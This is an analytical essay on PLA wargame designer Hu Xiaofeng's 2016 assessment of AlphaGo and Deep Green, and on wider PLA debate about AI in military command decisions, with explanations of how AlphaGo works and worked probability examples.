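# Hu Xiaofeng on AlphaGo and military command

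## Hu Xiaofeng, PLA wargaming and the AlphaGo match

Major General Hu Xiaofeng was the chief designer of computer wargames for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. A computer wargame is a simulation in which players command opposing forces and software works out the results. Hu built his at the National Defense University (NDU), the PLA's highest school for senior officers. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. On 24 March *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, published an article by Hu about the match. In *Battlefield Singularity*, the American analyst Elsa Kania (2017) translates its title as "The Man-Machine Game: Who is the 'Big Winner' in Future Warfare".

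Many people in the PLA commented on the match. Hu's view carried unusual weight because he had by then spent nineteen years on the closely related problem of getting a computer to represent a battle well enough for commanders to learn from it.

### A systems engineer at the National Defense University

In *The People's Liberation Army on Wargaming* (War on the Rocks, 2015), Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, pieced together Hu's career from Chinese news reports, and he qualifies much of it with "apparently" or "reportedly". Hu was among the first students to enter military education after China revived its national entrance examinations. He went to the newly re-established National University of Defense Technology, where he was one of the first to enrol in the systems engineering and mathematics department of Qian Xuesen, often called the father of China's nuclear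 and space programmes. Systems engineering deals with how the parts of a large undertaking affect one another, and senior officers believed that Chinese wargaming needed it. In 1997 Hu moved to NDU to take charge of the PLA's computer wargames, reportedly on the order of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body that commands the PLA.

PLA wargaming was weak when Hu took over the field. Mao had worried that a professional officer corps might become a rival to the Party, and the Cultural Revolution shut many military schools. It is unclear whether anyone ran wargames in those years. China set up its first research structure for operational planning analysis, a forerunner of its computer wargaming, in 1979. The Gulf War of 1990–91 persuaded the PLA that it was badly prepared for a high-technology war, and its effort to catch up produced simulation programs such as "Joint 99" and the "Red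 Star System". Officers were reluctant to use them. According to a Chinese verdict that Cheng quotes in War on the Rocks, "leaders don't trust it", staff offices did not know it and units did not want to use it.

Programmers and officers coordinated badly, and the resulting games were clunky. The ground forces' staff college at Shijiazhuang had its own wargaming centre, as apparently did the headquarters of the military regions, but their games had little in common and did not necessarily help the services train together. The results were also suspect because earlier Chinese wargames, including those without computers, tended either to follow a script, in which case losing taught an officer nothing about the plan, or to depend on somebody's subjective judgement.

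In 1999 the PLA decided to bring its scattered laboratories and wargaming efforts into one organisation. It put NDU at the centre and made Hu chief designer of the whole effort. At first he had trouble finding people who could write the programs. His team toured the military regions, interviewed hundreds of officers and wrote more than ten million lines of code.

The first product, the "Whetstone" series (Cheng also calls it "Sword Sharpening"), appeared in the early 2000s. It was the first Chinese exercise system to train commanders over an internal network for campaigns across a whole war zone. Hu then designed "Absolute Victory", China's first strategic-level computer wargames, which simulated economic and political factors as well as military ones. He also seems to have built an immersive multi-player game for practising strategic decisions. In 2007 he apparently began work on a system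 to link the strategic and campaign levels.

Players in these games mostly practised making decisions, whereas the older habit was to carry out procedures that a staff had worked out long before. Commanders faced a changing situation with incomplete information and little time, and the designers wanted the record to show afterwards which decisions had mattered and when. The designers also tried to address the complaint about trust. Players had more freedom to depart from the expected course, and when one game's results showed heavy casualties, they could see the algorithms behind the figure. This is an improvement on an umpire's opinion, though players still have to trust whoever wrote the algorithm.

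It is harder to say how well any of this worked. The praise that reaches Western readers comes from the Chinese press, where, for example, an unnamed group army chief of staff credited simulated uncertainty with thoroughly changing the way commanders think. Adoption is somewhat better evidence. By 2013, Chinese reports described wargames spreading from joint strategic problems down to tactical ones within a single service. Hu also kept working on the subject, and *Intelligent Wargaming System* (Hu and Qi, 2021) set out designs for the next generation.

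### An army without a recent war

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019), Kania describes intense concern in China about "peace disease", the softness that may develop in an army that doesn't fight. The PLA has carried out naval anti-piracy and peacekeeping missions, but these teach little about fighting a powerful enemy. Field exercises could partly make up for the lack of combat experience, but the PLA's had the same weakness as its early wargames. Kania describes the exercises as relatively scripted and rigid, though the PLA was trying to change that.

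That left simulation, which also suited the PLA's way of thinking. The PLA treats war as the subject of a "military science" and expects to derive concepts of fighting from study and modelling. Its researchers had already begun applying AI to military problems in the late 1980s and 1990s, using expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists.

The Taiwanese defence analyst Xie Peixue distinguishes two kinds of "computer wargame" in a chapter on American and Chinese wargaming, 謝 (2023), in *美中的科技競爭與兩用技術以「電腦兵棋」為例*. One developed from board games and trains people to make decisions. The other developed from operations research, the mathematical study of how to use resources, and runs a model many times with random variation so that analysts can compare the average results of different plans or mixes of forces. Commanders can fail safely in both, but neither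 can correct a wrong assumption as combat does. If the designers overrate a missile, every officer who trains on the game will overrate it too. The Jamestown Foundation article raises a similar concern, that the PLA might read too much into lessons from its games.

Wargames also have a more direct link to AlphaGo, because they can be used to test military AI. People who want AI to help commanders hope that it will shorten the time between observing and acting, predict the enemy's next step and recommend tactics, but nobody can test it in a real war first. An earlier article, *From Chess to Warfighting* (Xie, 謝 2021), concludes that builders must show that their AI can gain the upper hand in wargames before it can contribute to military decisions. Hu built the wargames, so he was one of the best people for an officer to ask in March 2016 whether a Go program had anything to offer a headquarters.

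### How AlphaGo works

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a Go board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both see the whole board at all times. The rules are few, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so no computer can search every line of play to the end. A program has to choose which moves to examine and judge positions without playing out every possible continuation.

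Yuandong Tian, a Facebook researcher who had built a competing program called DarkForest, analyzed the system two months after the match. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016) explains that AlphaGo has four components.

The policy network, a deep neural network that learns patterns from examples, proposes moves by scoring each of the 361 points on the board for the current position. Its first choice matched a strong human player's move 57% of the time. Tian compares its play to that of a master who doesn't stop to think, with a very good feel for the whole board but occasional silly mistakes in local fights, because the network does not estimate what a move is worth.

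The value network supplies that notion. It takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of the chance that a given side will win.

Fast rollouts are a second, cruder way to judge a position. A simple move-picker plays the game to the end, and the program records who won. The move-picker chooses the same move as strong players only 24.2% of the time, but it takes about two microseconds per move, roughly a thousandth of the time the policy network takes.

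Tree search joins these together. The program explores a branching tree of possible continuations, looking first at the moves that the policy network favours. When it reaches a new position *s*, it judges it by a weighted average:

V(*s*) = (1 − λ) · v(*s*) + λ · z

Here v(*s*) is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the rollout, and λ was 0.5, so the two counted equally. The search then passes the results back up the tree. As it visits a move more often, it relies less on the policy network's initial probability for that move and more on how often the move has led to good positions.

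Tests of weakened versions show how much each component contributed. They used Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. On a single machine, the full program scored 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the rollouts and 2,077 without the policy network. Tian explains the first two drops by saying that the value network matters more in the quiet opening, while rollouts matter more in complicated fights over which stones live.

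DeepMind trained the networks in stages. First it trained the policy network to predict moves from records of games between strong human players. Then a copy of that network played against itself and was adjusted to favour moves that led to wins, a method called reinforcement learning. Finally, DeepMind generated thirty million games of self-play, took one position from each and trained the value network to predict the winner. Using many positions from the same game would have led the network to memorise games instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions look almost identical and share the same result.

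Tian thinks self-play mattered less to AlphaGo than popular accounts suggest. The finished program used a policy network trained on human games, because the self-taught version chose moves with too little variety for the search to work with. Reinforcement learning mainly supplied better examples for the value network. AlphaGo depended on a huge stock of expert games, and even a slightly larger board, say 21 by 21, would have meant collecting new examples and training again, whereas a professional would adjust after a few dozen games. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, accordingly classes AlphaGo as "narrow" AI, built for one task, but credits it with creative tactics that no human player had anticipated.

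The 4–1 result surprised specialists because many had expected it to take another ten to thirty years. A chess program can estimate who is ahead by adding up the value of the pieces, but a Go program can't. Older Go programs relied on rules that their programmers had spent years refining by hand. AlphaGo also improved quickly at the end. In October 2015, its single-machine version had only just reached professional standard.

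Lee won only the fourth game, but DeepMind's rating of 4,500 for the match version of AlphaGo, if accurate, implied a better than 99% chance of winning each game and hence a score of 5–0. Lee's 78th move in that game was an unusual one that DarkForest's policy network ranked only 31st. For more than ten moves afterwards, AlphaGo still estimated that it was far ahead. Tian offers several guesses about the cause. The search may have spent too little time on a move that the policy network rated unlikely. The value network had learned from self-play in which both sides misjudged local fights, so it may have learned the same mistakes. And the rating came from matches between versions of AlphaGo, which would not expose a weakness that they all shared.

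### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

PLA writers discussed the match in terms of "informatized" (*xinxihua*) and "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*) warfare. Informatized warfare is organised around networks, sensors and data. Intelligentized warfare is the stage they expect next, in which AI will be as central to fighting and command as information technology is now. Major General Wang Kebin, who directed informatization in the PLA's former General Staff Department, described a three-step progression from digital equipment to networks to intelligence. Kania connects the last two steps by arguing that networks and sensors had given PLA commanders more data than they could process, and that AI might let them use it at machine speed.

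The PLA was using the term "intelligentization" before the AlphaGo match. An article on "missile intelligentization" appeared in the Chinese journal *Tactical Missile Technology* in 2004. From 2006 Liu Zhong, at the National University of Defense Technology, worked on making the PLA's command systems more intelligent, and by December 2015 his team had reportedly supplied a new system to some units, at least as an experiment. In January 2016 Dai Hao, a researcher at a PLA institute, was promoting the "intelligentization" of military command information systems. These uses concern particular equipment, so they are weaker evidence that the PLA already had a settled idea of a new kind of war. China's 2019 defence white paper, as quoted by War on the Rocks, still described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

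## What Hu argued in 2016

Hu's argument about AlphaGo starts from Deep Green, an older programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military. Deep Green was meant to help commanders generate plans and simulate their outcomes during a battle. Hu and Rong Ming wrote about it in the first 2016 issue of the *Journal of Command and Control*, so Hu was probably studying it before AlphaGo played Lee. On 13 July his lecture "The Challenge of the Intelligentization of Command Information Systems" appeared online. A command information system is the software and networks through which a headquarters collects reports and sends out orders. That year Hu also published an article under nearly the same title with two NDU colleagues, Guo Shengming and He Xiaoyuan. Its subtitle named both Deep Green and AlphaGo.

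The texts of the lecture and the article with Rong have not been found, so the argument has to be reconstructed from closely related work. *Challenges and trends in intelligent military information system* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2016) is the closest source. Hu was the third of its five authors, all at NDU, and they submitted it on 30 June, two weeks before the lecture went online. Its abstract gives the main steps of the argument. The evidence for Hu's comparison of Go with wargames is later and second-hand. It comes from *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a paper on AlphaGo that Hu published in 2017.

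### Deep Green

Kania dates Deep Green to the mid-2000s, which is a little early. DARPA was still asking for proposals in July 2007, when Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007) quoted the announcement. Work was under way by April 2008, according to *Beyond Chess* (2008), in which the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute describes its $5.9 million share. Colonel John Surdu conceived the programme and managed it at DARPA.

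A staff normally plans before the fighting starts and adds a few alternatives in case things go wrong. The battle then departs from the plan, and the staff has to replan when it has the least time. Deep Green would have kept planning throughout the battle, so that the commander had options ready before needing them. The aim, in a phrase Kania quotes, was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle", which means deciding faster than the enemy can respond.

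The system had three main parts. The first, Commander's Associate, turned a sketch into a plan. A commander might draw an arrow to a bridge on a digital map and say which battalion should take it and by when. The software had to recognise the drawing and the speech, work out what the commander wanted and fill in the details. This is difficult because the details depend on things an arrow doesn't show, such as whether the battalion should hold the bridge or only stop the enemy from using it.

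The second part, Blitzkrieg, combined the options open to each side and simulated what might follow. The number of possible futures grows very quickly. If each side has three options, there are nine combinations after one round of decisions, 81 after two and 59,049 after five. USC Information Sciences Institute mentions that the system might use extra computers if the situation was dire enough or the problem hard enough, but these are of limited help because each further round multiplies the work by nine. The software has to leave out most of the possible futures, so it needs a way to identify which ones it can safely ignore.

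Crystal Ball, the third part, compared reports from the battle with the simulated futures and estimated which one was unfolding. Suppose two futures seem equally likely, and the enemy crosses a river in only one of them. If a report of bridging equipment near the bank is three times as likely when the enemy intends to cross, its arrival raises the chance of a crossing from 50% to 75%. The system could then drop the futures that had become improbable and use its computing power on the rest. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, from an American association for military communications, describes the result as an aid that recognises when a plan is failing and prompts officers to decide at key times. But the "three times as likely" estimate would be wrong if the enemy had moved the equipment there to be seen. And if the enemy were doing something nobody had simulated, the system would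 still rank one of its simulated futures as the most likely.

Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had studied the programme before Hu did. In *A Study on Impact of "Deep Green" on Command and Control*, Zhou, Huang and Huang (2013) single out the way Deep Green embeds simulation within a command system, where the simulation can support an operation already in progress. This interested Hu, probably because he had spent his career building simulations for training, and Deep Green was meant to run one during a real battle.

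The American accounts from 2007 and 2008 describe what DARPA hoped to build, but don't show that the whole system ever worked in a headquarters. By 2017 Kania was writing about Deep Green in the past tense, though she thought the PLA might achieve something comparable in the foreseeable future.

### Why it fell short

Hu and his co-authors were less hopeful about the technology available to Deep Green. Guo and colleagues grant that military information systems had achieved a great deal in recent decades, but say the bottleneck is what they call intelligent cognitive technology, meaning a machine's ability to understand, reason and decide. Deep Green is their main example of the gap between existing systems and what a headquarters needs.

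Each part of the programme runs into this bottleneck. Commander's Associate has to understand the person holding the pen. Blitzkrieg needs a simulated enemy that makes sensible decisions, or it will produce battles that no competent opponent would fight. Crystal Ball has to work out from reports and sensor data what is happening in a battle and what the enemy intends. A computer can plot twenty vehicles moving east without determining whether they are retreating, bringing up ammunition or creating a diversion. Better sensors would give it more accurate positions but might not answer that question.

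Hu's 2017 paper apparently took this argument further. As Yin and colleagues summarise it, the crux of wargaming is to simulate intelligent human behaviour, and Hu listed five difficulties that come down to understanding the situation and deciding correctly. In 2021 he still saw modelling cognition as the main problem for wargaming systems.

Hu's diagnosis of Deep Green is plausible but hard to confirm from outside. Research programmes also disappoint because money runs out, data arrive late or in the wrong format, or officers don't trust the product. The PLA's early simulation programs had suffered badly from such distrust. Hu could still be right about cognition, but a machine that understood battles better would not by itself have guaranteed Deep Green's success.

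### What AlphaGo changed

Blitzkrieg needs to choose which branches to follow and judge where they lead. In Go, AlphaGo's policy network does the first and its value network does the second. AlphaGo also learned both skills from examples instead of hand-written rules. That mattered for command because experienced officers often cannot say exactly how they read a situation. If a network could learn the skill from battle records, nobody would have to describe it first.

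Guo and colleagues describe deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo's networks, as bringing opportunities and challenges to military information systems. Using data from NDU's wargame exercises, they trained networks to assess the threat posed by a force and to judge whether the operational situation was favourable or unfavourable. The second task resembles that of AlphaGo's value network. They report preliminary success and claim only that the method has potential value.

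That caution seems right to me as a description of the result, and there are further reasons for it.

AlphaGo's value network learned from thirty million games. An exercise for senior officers occupies many people for days, so NDU can only have had a tiny fraction as many examples. The records also come from a simulation, so a network trained on them would learn the simulation's mistakes, just as officers do. A network that sees both sides' units, as an umpire does, is much easier to build than one that sees only what one commander could see, but it would be little use in a war.

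Kania reports that Hu was also working on an artificially intelligent Blue Force, the side that plays the enemy in PLA wargames. This use of AI was closer to what AlphaGo had done, since a wargame has fixed rules and a computer can play it repeatedly at no risk to anyone. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, officers could train against a cleverer opponent and get a better idea of how the PLA compares with a powerful enemy.

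These two purposes can require different programs. For training, it may be enough that the program is difficult to beat. To show how China would fare against the United States, it has to fight as American commanders would. A program that learns only from winning may exploit a quirk in the simulation in ways that no real army could. This is one reason to take seriously Hu's emphasis on simulating human behaviour, which is a different goal from playing well.

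### From Go to war

Some Chinese writers thought Go and war were very alike. One commentary that Kania quotes says "the board may be likened to the battlefield" and compares the player to a commander planning strategy. Go and war are alike at a high level, since both involve judging a whole position and giving up something in one place to gain elsewhere, but they are much less alike in the features that made Go learnable for a machine.

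Yin and colleagues, writing six years after Hu's paper, name several differences between wargames and the games that AI had mastered. The sides in a wargame are unequal. Black and White in Go have the same kind of stones and nearly the same task, so AlphaGo could learn by playing itself. If one side is landing an army and the other is defending a coast, a program has to learn two different jobs. Wargames also involve chance. The same attack may succeed once and fail the next time, so a single result is poor evidence of whether the decision was good. The decisions also carry high risks, and a commander who loses a fleet early may be unable to recover.

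Hidden information probably does the most damage to a direct transfer. An invented example, which is not Hu's, shows how. An enemy has hidden ten identical units among twenty possible sites, with at most one unit at each. The number of possible arrangements is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

All of them look the same to the commander, who sees a map with twenty marked sites and no units. AlphaGo's value network needs a single position, *s*, for its estimate v(*s*), and the commander doesn't have one to give it. The nearest equivalent is an average over every arrangement that fits the commander's observations, *o*, with each weighted by its probability:

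V(*o*) = Σ p(*s* | *o*) · v(*s*)

Suppose a road runs past five of the sites. An attack along it succeeds if at most two units are waiting there and fails if there are three or more. If every arrangement is equally likely, the attack succeeds in exactly half of them, 92,378, so the estimate is 50%. In Go, 50% would describe an even position. Here, the enemy's arrangement has already settled the result, and the 50% reflects the commander's ignorance of it.

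Go also has sudden reversals. Yu Kai, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, explained in a 2016 interview that positions in Go are hard to evaluate because one wrong move can lose the game while barely changing the board. Both players can see that move, however. If the enemy in the example moves a third unit to the road at night, the attack goes from certain success to certain failure without any change to the commander's map.

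If a patrol checks one of the five roadside sites and finds it empty, the chance of success rises to about 67%. If it finds a unit, the chance drops to about 33%. So a commander has reason to spend time and risk lives just to gather information, whereas a Go player never needs to make a move for that purpose.

A program that handles each arrangement as if it were a Go position can make a worse error. If there were a second road, past five other sites and with the same rule for success, the program could go through all 184,756 arrangements, choose the better road in each and average the results. At least one road is open in 149,630 of them, so it would report an 81% chance of success. But the real commander has to pick a road without knowing the arrangement, and each road works only half the time. The program's estimate is 31 percentage points too high because it assumes that the commander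 can see the hidden units.

The difficulty is in finding the right probabilities, not in the number of arrangements. A laptop can list 184,756 arrangements almost at once, and Go has vastly more positions. The figures so far assume that the enemy scattered the units at random, but an enemy who expects an attack along the road will guard it. Suppose there is an even chance that the enemy has deliberately put three or more units there, and that otherwise the placement is random. The estimate for that road then falls from 50% to 25%, only because of a judgement about what the enemy is thinking. Making that judgement is part of situation understanding, and the example supports Hu's decision to put situation understanding before the choice of action.

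Hidden information does not necessarily put a problem beyond AI. Poker players hide their cards, and Yin and colleagues include Texas hold'em among the games they compare with wargames. But poker players know what is in the deck, while a commander has no list of the enemy's forces and has to estimate even the number of units, which the example provided.

### What remained for the commander

In Hu's 2016 work, computers assist the people who make decisions. In *Wargaming*, Hu and Luo (2016) present wargaming as auxiliary support for managing complex systems, whose many parts affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. They argue that such systems need their own kind of management and that wargames can help with the decisions involved. Kania also describes Hu's research on command as a search for intelligent assistance. It is less clear whether Hu thought in 2016 that some decisions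 must always stay with a person, or only that machines were not yet good enough to make them.

Hu's main objection to handing command to machines was that they could not understand a situation. This is a technical objection, so it weakens as machines improve. An objection based on responsibility, that somebody must answer for an order to attack, would still apply however much the software improved.

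A machine that only assists a commander can still have a lot of influence over decisions. In a system like Deep Green, software would fill in the details of a plan, choose which futures to simulate and prompt the commander when it was time to decide. The commander would still approve each decision. But a commander who saw the mistaken 81% in the example might order an attack they would have rejected had they seen the true figure of 50%, and would have little chance of spotting the error in the middle of a battle.

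## How the rest of the PLA read the match, 2016 to 2017

Hu wanted machines to assist a commander who would still make the decisions. Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College doubted that the commander would have time to make them. Chen's article appeared on China Military Online, a PLA news site, on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee and six days before Hu's own article on the match. In it, Chen foresaw a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting moves too fast for the human mind to follow.

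English-language readers know Chen's article, and most of the others from these two years, through Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*. Kania paraphrases more than she quotes and sometimes combines several authors' views, so it can be hard to tell how much any one of them claimed.

### Too fast for a commander

In Kania's account of the singularity, each side uses AI to decide faster and seize the initiative, until the pace is too fast for any officer to take part in every decision. The commander then moves from being "in the loop", making each decision, to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority but taking no part in most decisions. Machines do most of the fighting, but even in Chen Hanghui's forecast people remain the planners, administrators and commanders.

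Some invented numbers show why speed might force this change. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check and approve a machine's recommendation, and the situation changes at random, on average once every ten minutes. The chance that nothing has changed by the time the officer approves is

e^(−2/10) ≈ 82%.

If the situation changes every thirty seconds on average, the chance that it stays the same for two minutes is e^(−2/0.5), or about 2%. The officer is then nearly always approving an answer to a situation that no longer exists. A faster machine doesn't help, because the officer causes the delay.

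On these assumptions, the singularity would arrive at very different times for different tasks. A ship under missile attack is close to the second case, and Kania notes that air and missile defences already relied heavily on automation. A headquarters planning a landing some weeks ahead is far from that case.

AlphaGo's victory is weak evidence for any of this. Go players take turns, and Lee and AlphaGo each had two hours on the clock. AlphaGo won because it chose better moves, and it could not have gained an extra move by thinking faster. The argument about speed fits better with the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the American colonel John Boyd that PLA authors often use. The aim of Deep Green was also to get through the loop faster than the enemy.

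Hu's objection concerned the second step, orienting, which is roughly what he called situation understanding. A system that orients badly will only reach the wrong decision sooner. But Hu and Chen Hanghui could both have been right, because Hu was assessing the technology of 2016 and Chen was forecasting a later war. Kania records no exchange between them.

### The workshop and the fear of falling behind

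In April the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and what it meant for military command and decision-making. The Academy of Military Science, which publishes the journal, advises the CMC directly and formulates strategy and doctrine. Kania writes that leading thinkers from the Academy, NDU and the National University of Defense Technology took part, but does not name them. Hu worked on this subject at NDU, so he may well have attended, but no available source confirms it.

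Kania cites the summary for the PLA's fear of a new "generational gap" with the US military. The PLA had failed to keep up when information technology changed warfare, and the Pentagon was now trying to restore its lead with AI and robotics through its Third Offset strategy. AlphaGo made the fear more concrete because its developer, DeepMind, was based in London but belonged to Google. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, Kania describes the program as a high-profile demonstration of how sophisticated American AI was.

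The worry predated the match. Pang Hongliang, a professor at NDU's Strategic Research Institute, had published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s. On 28 January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo played Lee, he wrote in *PLA Daily* that the "intelligentization military revolution" was dawning. Kania cites that article as an example of how closely PLA researchers followed the Third Offset. Her claim that a game, rather than a war, had deeply informed the PLA's thinking about AI is therefore a little too strong. The match gave PLA authors a vivid example for an argument some of them were already making.

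Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya published an article in the July issue of *China Military Science* on the challenges military command would face in an age of intelligentization. Kania doesn't give either author's post and cites the article only for the point that the need to think faster in battle could make commanders rely more on AI. That point is closer to Chen Hanghui's concern than to Hu's.

### What the Joint Staff Department asked for

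The most authoritative response came from the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which would have to use any such system. The department's duties include operational planning, command and control, and assessing combat capability, according to a defence ministry spokesman cited by the *Global Times* reporter Guo Yuandan (2016). On 15 August 2016 the department published an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, on building a command system for joint operations, in which several services fight together.

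The occasion was a speech by Xi Jinping, who had visited the CMC's joint operations command centre on 20 April as its commander-in-chief and heard video reports from the five regional theatre commands. Xinhua (2016) reported that he wanted a command organisation that was loyal, efficient and able to win, and that he called for "extraordinary measures" to train people for joint command. Guo Yuandan reported that Xi urged officers to study how to win informatized wars, still the PLA's ordinary term for modern warfare.

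The department's article was formally a study of this speech, but it also set out what the department wanted from AI. According to Kania, the department saw "tremendous potential" in three areas: operational command, planning and "deduction", and decision support. Deduction (*tuiyan*) seems to cover planning, analysis, wargaming and simulation, which would include Hu's field. The department also wanted big data and cloud computing in the joint command system. It cited AlphaGo's victory as a demonstration of AI's potential in all three areas.

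This was a call to build something, which went further than a call for research. It was not a decision to let machines command, and Kania reports no rule in the article about which decisions a machine might take alone. She also found no formal PLA strategy for AI as late as November 2017. The Chinese government's national AI plan of July 2017 used similar language, listing support for command decisions, military deduction and defence equipment among the intended uses.

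Hu shared the department's aim but disagreed about how much the match had proved. The department drew conclusions about operational command directly from AlphaGo's victory, whereas Hu and his colleagues still saw machine understanding as the bottleneck. Kania records that Hu was a visiting scholar working on AI at the University of California from about 1987 to 1990, when many expert systems were falling short of their promise. That experience may have made him slower to generalise from one success.

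### Could AI replace commanders?

On 12 January 2017 Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, published "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?" on China Military Online. Kania cites Yuan for the view that AlphaGo marked a turning point because AI had shown that it could analyse and plan at something like the level that war requires, and might even surpass the human mind. This is a large claim to base on Go, where the whole board is always visible. Kania does not report how Yuan answered the question in the title.

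Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, was at least as excited about AI in general. In March he predicted a profound military revolution and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" But he thought the highest form of future intelligence would be a hybrid of human and machine, so he could expect AI to transform war without expecting it to replace the commander.

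AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, China's top player, at Wuzhen in May. Chinese censors forbade websites to show the match live, and Kania suggests this may have been because officials were sensitive about Google. The military press discussed the result anyway. On 8 June *PLA Daily* published "Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Commanders?" by Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, the commentary that likened the Go board to a battlefield. Their comparison supports the idea that a program good at Go might become good at war. Hu's paper of the same year emphasised simulating human behaviour instead.

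A week after Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao's commentary, *PLA Daily* carried an article with a more modest proposal, to use AI in combat training. PLA commentators had noticed that AlphaGo surprised human players with its own tactics, and hoped similar programs could make exercises harder and less predictable. This use depends much less on the likeness between Go and war. A strange move by the machine can teach officers something in an exercise even if it is a bad one, but in a real battle it could get people killed.

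Zhu Qichao, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, drew a more cautious lesson from Ke Jie's defeat. In *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, he argued that AI may never replace human ingenuity and that an enemy could corrupt it with malware. If a drone causes a humanitarian catastrophe, the blame might fall on the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer or the commander, and Zhu expected AI to make blame even harder to assign. He wrote the article in English for *China Daily*, a state newspaper with many foreign readers, so it is better evidence of what a PLA academic would tell foreigners than of what officers were telling each other.

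PLA researchers also worried about a shortage of training data, and not only of wargame records. An army has trouble compiling complete data even about itself, and far more trouble getting it about an enemy. According to Kania, Chinese specialists believed that the "art of command", which takes creativity and ingenuity, could not yet be automated. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, by contrast, hoped that big data and cloud computing would make command more "scientific" and the battlefield more transparent. Hu's diagnosis of Deep Green suggests that a clearer view of the battlefield would not be enough.

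On 29 September Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence" on China Military Online. They warned that AI was not "all powerful" and wanted the PLA to choose uses for it according to real military needs. But in July Li Renbo and Tian Qiong had proposed using AI in small, scattered units, where, in Kania's summary, it might help with missions, ideological work and even psychological counselling. Of the 2017 authors, Li Renbo and Huang Jin seem closest to Hu in their caution about AI, though their reported objection is about priorities and his was about what machines could understand.

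### Kania's reading, and her doubts about it

Kania concluded that the PLA might be less averse than the US military to taking humans out of the loop if doing so gave it an advantage. PLA authors discussed the possibility openly and wrote relatively little about the legal and ethical issues. American leaders had made public promises, such as Ashton Carter's statement as defence secretary that the United States would "never" pursue true autonomy. In a paper submitted to a United Nations conference in December 2016, China called for international regulation of fully autonomous weapons, but Kania doubted that the paper was a good guide to the PLA's conduct.

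Her other argument is about how the PLA commands. Senior officers keep authority at the top and are reluctant to trust subordinates. Information technology has made this worse, because a general with a good network can bypass the ranks in between and direct a small unit personally, a practice called "skip-echelon command". In a June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge, Kania gave these habits as a reason to expect the PLA to rely more on AI, which might let leaders work around people they didn't trust.

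By November Kania had added the counterpoint that leaders who won't delegate to officers may not want to delegate to software either, for fear of losing control. The PLA is also the Party's army, and the Party has political reasons to be wary of machines that speak or act unpredictably. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party, which one of them reportedly called "corrupt and incompetent". She thought an early move to full autonomy was unlikely and doubted that the PLA had any consensus on the matter.

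Centralised command could have both effects, depending on what the machine does. A general who distrusts battalion commanders might welcome drones that carry out orders exactly but refuse a system that chooses the objective. AI would then take over work from junior officers while the general kept the important decisions. AI would also be a tempting remedy for the shortage of joint commanders that worried Xi, although Kania points out that automated systems often need more highly trained people to run them.

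The comparison with the United States is the weaker part of Kania's case because it sets official American policy beside articles by individual Chinese officers and academics. Americans outside government speculated too. In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain published "On Hyperwar", which imagined combat with almost no human decisions. Chen Hanghui, Kania's main source for the singularity, also did not propose removing the commander's final authority.

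Later PLA writing mostly favoured sharing decisions between people and machines. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida (2022) found that PLA writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm, with AI and officers complementing each other in command. That leaves open whether the officer's judgement or the machine's recommendation prevails when the two conflict and there are only seconds to decide.

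## How the argument fared, 2017 to 2026

In September 2017, eighteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee, a wargame program beat human teams at Hu's university, during a forum on AI and wargaming at NDU's Joint Operations Academy. The China Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional association, co-sponsored the forum. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, the program, CASIA-Prophet 1.0, won seven to one with no human intervention, and in December it beat top teams three to one. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the program, so it was not Hu's own work.

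The score is unlikely to have been luck. A program evenly matched with its opponents would win seven or more games out of eight only about 3.5% of the time. Prophet's margin of superiority is harder to estimate. If the December games are treated as comparable and included, it won ten out of twelve, which is consistent with a long-run win rate anywhere between about 52% and 98%.

Kania writes that these contests began with simple land battles, but does not say how many units each side had, what Prophet could see or how it worked. In later work from the same institute, Yin and colleagues describe wargames in which line of sight and concealment limit what each side sees, so Prophet probably faced hidden enemies. They also write that most programs entered in Chinese contests since 2017 have followed rules that programmers based on the experience of good players. Prophet 1.0 may well have worked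 this way too, in which case it had less in common with AlphaGo than its victory suggests.

*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* (張, 2026), published in a Taiwanese navy journal, makes the bolder claim that Prophet can work out the positions and intentions of hidden units when its sensors are jammed. Its evidence is press coverage of the 2017 contest, which is not enough to establish that ability.

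The result shows that a machine could give all the orders in a wargame and beat people at it. But a program can win such a game by keeping track of every unit throughout, even if it cannot infer what the enemy is trying to do. War also brings events that the designers left out. Yin and colleagues mention wrecked bridges, bad weather, poor morale and unexpected reinforcements, and say that researchers had done little work on how programs handle them.

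### An enemy made of software

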